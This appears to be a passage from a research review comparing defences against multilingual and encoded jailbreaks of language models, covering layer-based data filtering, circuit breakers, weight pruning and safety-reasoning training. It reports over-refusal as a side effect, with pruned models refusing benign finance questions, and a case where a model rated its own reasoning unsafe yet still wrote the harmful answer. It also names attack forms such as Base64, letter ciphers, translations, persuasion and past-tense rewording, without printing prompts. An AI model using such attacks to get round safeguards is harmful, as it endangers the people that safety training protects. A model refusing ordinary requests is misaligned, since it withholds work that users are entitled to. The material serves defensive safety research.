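Li and colleagues score each training example to keep out those that weaken refusal. For a given layer, the score is the example's similarity to a set of unsafe answers minus its similarity to a set of safe ones. They add the score at a layer that matters in many languages (layer 8 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) to the average score at layers that matter for the example's own language. They then train on the 20% of examples with the lowest totals.

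Across four models and three multilingual benchmarks, training on data chosen by a filter that reads several layers led to 61% fewer harmful responses than training on randomly chosen data. With a filter that reads a single layer, the reduction was 55%. The comparison between the two filters is fair and suggests that the extra layers bring a modest benefit. Both reductions are measured against random selection, so they do not show whether the models were as safe as before the new training.

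The source of the data mattered more than the number of layers. The multi-layer filter cut harmful responses by 39% with examples from Aya, a general collection in 65 languages, and by 82% with examples labelled safe in a safety dataset. This may be because the safest-looking answers in a safety dataset include many refusals, in which case the filter would add refusal training as well as remove risky examples. Counting refusals of benign requests would help to test this, but the main results cover only harmful responses and ability. Maths and coding scores stayed within about a point of the original models' scores.

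### Acting on the harmful answer

The repairs so far mostly depend on the model recognising harm in a request, whatever its surface form. A harmful answer may be easier to recognise, because the model has to produce the same dangerous instructions whether someone asks for them in Swahili, in Base64 or in a program.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced circuit breakers, a training method that pushes a model's activations on harmful texts away from their original directions while keeping its activations on ordinary text nearly unchanged. The researchers applied it to Llama-3-8B at layers 10 and 20 of 32 (31% and 63% depth). When the trained model starts to produce harmful content, its activations no longer support a coherent continuation.

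Later tests of circuit breakers gave mixed results. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, found that they cut the success rate of persuasively reworded requests against Llama-3-8B from 32% to 4%, and that of past-tense requests from 21% to 2%. But Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, list circuit breakers among the defences that later work found were not robust.

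Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. They collected such answers from jailbroken copies of three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then gave each weight W a score:

score = W × (change in loss per unit of W)

The loss is high when the model finds the harmful answer unlikely. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 scores −0.1, and setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1, so the weight helps the model write that answer. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except for those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

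Removing the selected weights sharply reduced harmfulness in all three models, even when the researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer for the model or had already disabled its ability to refuse. When refusal had been disabled, the model often produced incoherent text. Removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network did not have this effect. Removing weights found using only malware examples also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

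The weights that support writing harmful answers were spread over many layers, whereas those that support refusal could be confined to a few neighbouring layers.

Orgad and colleagues tested pruning against four changes of surface form: Base64 encoding, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, the two combined, and MultiJail's translations into nine languages. They report that pruning reduced harmfulness in a similar way. The encoding tests may be uninformative about the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which could not decode Base64 in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. The translations are a better test of whether the repair survives a change of form.

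Pruning mostly preserved general abilities, though instruction following declined the most. The pruned models also refused benign requests more often, including ordinary questions about finance. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, although they sometimes refused to do so. Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful answers, so pruning gives little protection against someone who can retrain the model. Orgad and colleagues present the work as a study of how models are organised, not as a defence ready for use.

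### Reasoning before answering

Wang and colleagues, who do not look for the right layer, argue that ordinary refusal training teaches a model a shortcut from familiar harmful requests to a stock refusal, leaving its broader knowledge of harm unused.

As evidence, they sampled many answers to each prompt and kept the best. With 64 samples, the success rate of persuasive rewording against an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 92% to 32%. They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs but does not use it consistently. This is weak evidence, because repeated sampling can also produce a refusal by chance. A model that refuses at random 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95^64, or 96%, chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries.

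Safety Reasoning with Guidelines trains a model to reason through each request in writing. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, following guidelines to reason in steps, check its progress, score its own safety from 0 to 1 and base the final answer on that score. Other models then removed examples that broke the guidelines or did not end in refusal. The trained model receives only the request, without the guidelines, and has to produce the reasoning on its own.

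This could help with a request whose meaning becomes clear only in the late layers, because the model runs through all its layers again for each word it writes.

The researchers compared this with training on direct refusals to the same harmful requests.

| Attack success (%) | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak prompts | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
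| Prompt about ciphers, readable text | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| Automated rewording | 96.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Training on reasoning examples helped against every attack. The comparison is fair in that both versions started from the same base model and GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers, though the reasoning examples contain much more text. None of the attacks strictly tests a new surface form, since even the cipher attack, which comes from Yuan and colleagues, leaves the request readable. Adding a guideline about role-play cut the success rate of automated rewording against the 8B model from 68% to 14%, but the researchers added it after seeing which attacks had worked.

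In a smaller experiment, training with reasoning steps alone barely reduced the success rate of published jailbreak prompts, from 31.5% with refusal training to 30%. The rate fell to 11% when the model also checked its reasoning, and to 4.5% when it had to base its answer on the safety score it gave that reasoning. Without that requirement, one model gave its reasoning a safety score of 0.0 and still wrote the harmful answer.

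On Llama-3-8B, the two methods that act on internal representations did better than training with reasoning. Persuasion attacks succeeded 26% of the time after training with reasoning, 4% with circuit breakers and 2% with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to stay safe while its activations are disturbed. Attacks that put the request in the past tense succeeded 6%, 2% and 2% of the time, respectively. The other three attacks hardly worked even on the original model, so their results can't be used to compare the methods. The starting model, attacks and judge were the same for all three methods, but the training data differed.

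The reasoning models scored 2 to 3 points higher on average than the refusal-trained ones on coding, maths and tool use. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the models refused benign requests, and did not compare ability with the other two methods.

### Which results are comparable

Rates from different papers do not show which repair is best, even when the model and benchmark match, because the rates before repair can differ by more than the effect of many repairs. For Llama-3.1-8B on Bengali MultiJail prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 65.7% before any repair, with GPT-4o as judge, while Shin and Hwang's two judges put the rate of unsafe answers at 42.8% and 36.6%.

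Some comparisons within a single paper are also weak. Zhang and colleagues report an average rate of 3.4% for Llama, against 5.1% for an earlier multilingual training method, but the earlier method used different training data. The paper's figures for LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights, are identical for Gemma and Llama on both benchmarks, probably because of a copying error.

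The table therefore compares each repair with a baseline from the same study.

| Repair | Where it acts | Forms tested | Result | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training English safety neurons | Attention weights in every layer | Translations, including languages left out of training | Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 31% to 2%; 15% in Bengali when left out | A few examples only |
| Swapping layers | Mainly middle layers | Translations into four languages | Unsafe answers from language-trained Llama from 54% to 31%, or from 38% to 19%, depending on the judge | Not measured |
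| Clamping the refusal direction | One layer | Translations into six languages | Large rises in refusal in four African languages; mostly falls in Arabic | From 0 to 100% refused |
| Steering after harm detection | One middle layer | Translations into six low-resource languages | Average harm gap from 34 to 55 points | Refusals from 9.8% to 12.7% |
| Filtering data with several layers | Choice of training data | Multilingual benchmarks | 61% fewer harmful responses than random data; 55% fewer with one layer | Not measured |
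| Circuit breakers | Layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B | Reworded English | Success of persuasion from 32% to 4% | Not measured in this test |
| Pruning harmful generation | Weights across many layers | Base64, a letter cipher and nine languages | Less harmful answers in all forms | More refusals |
| Reasoning before answering | All layers, over many written tokens | Reworded English | Success of persuasion on the 8B model 44%, against 92% after refusal training | Not measured |
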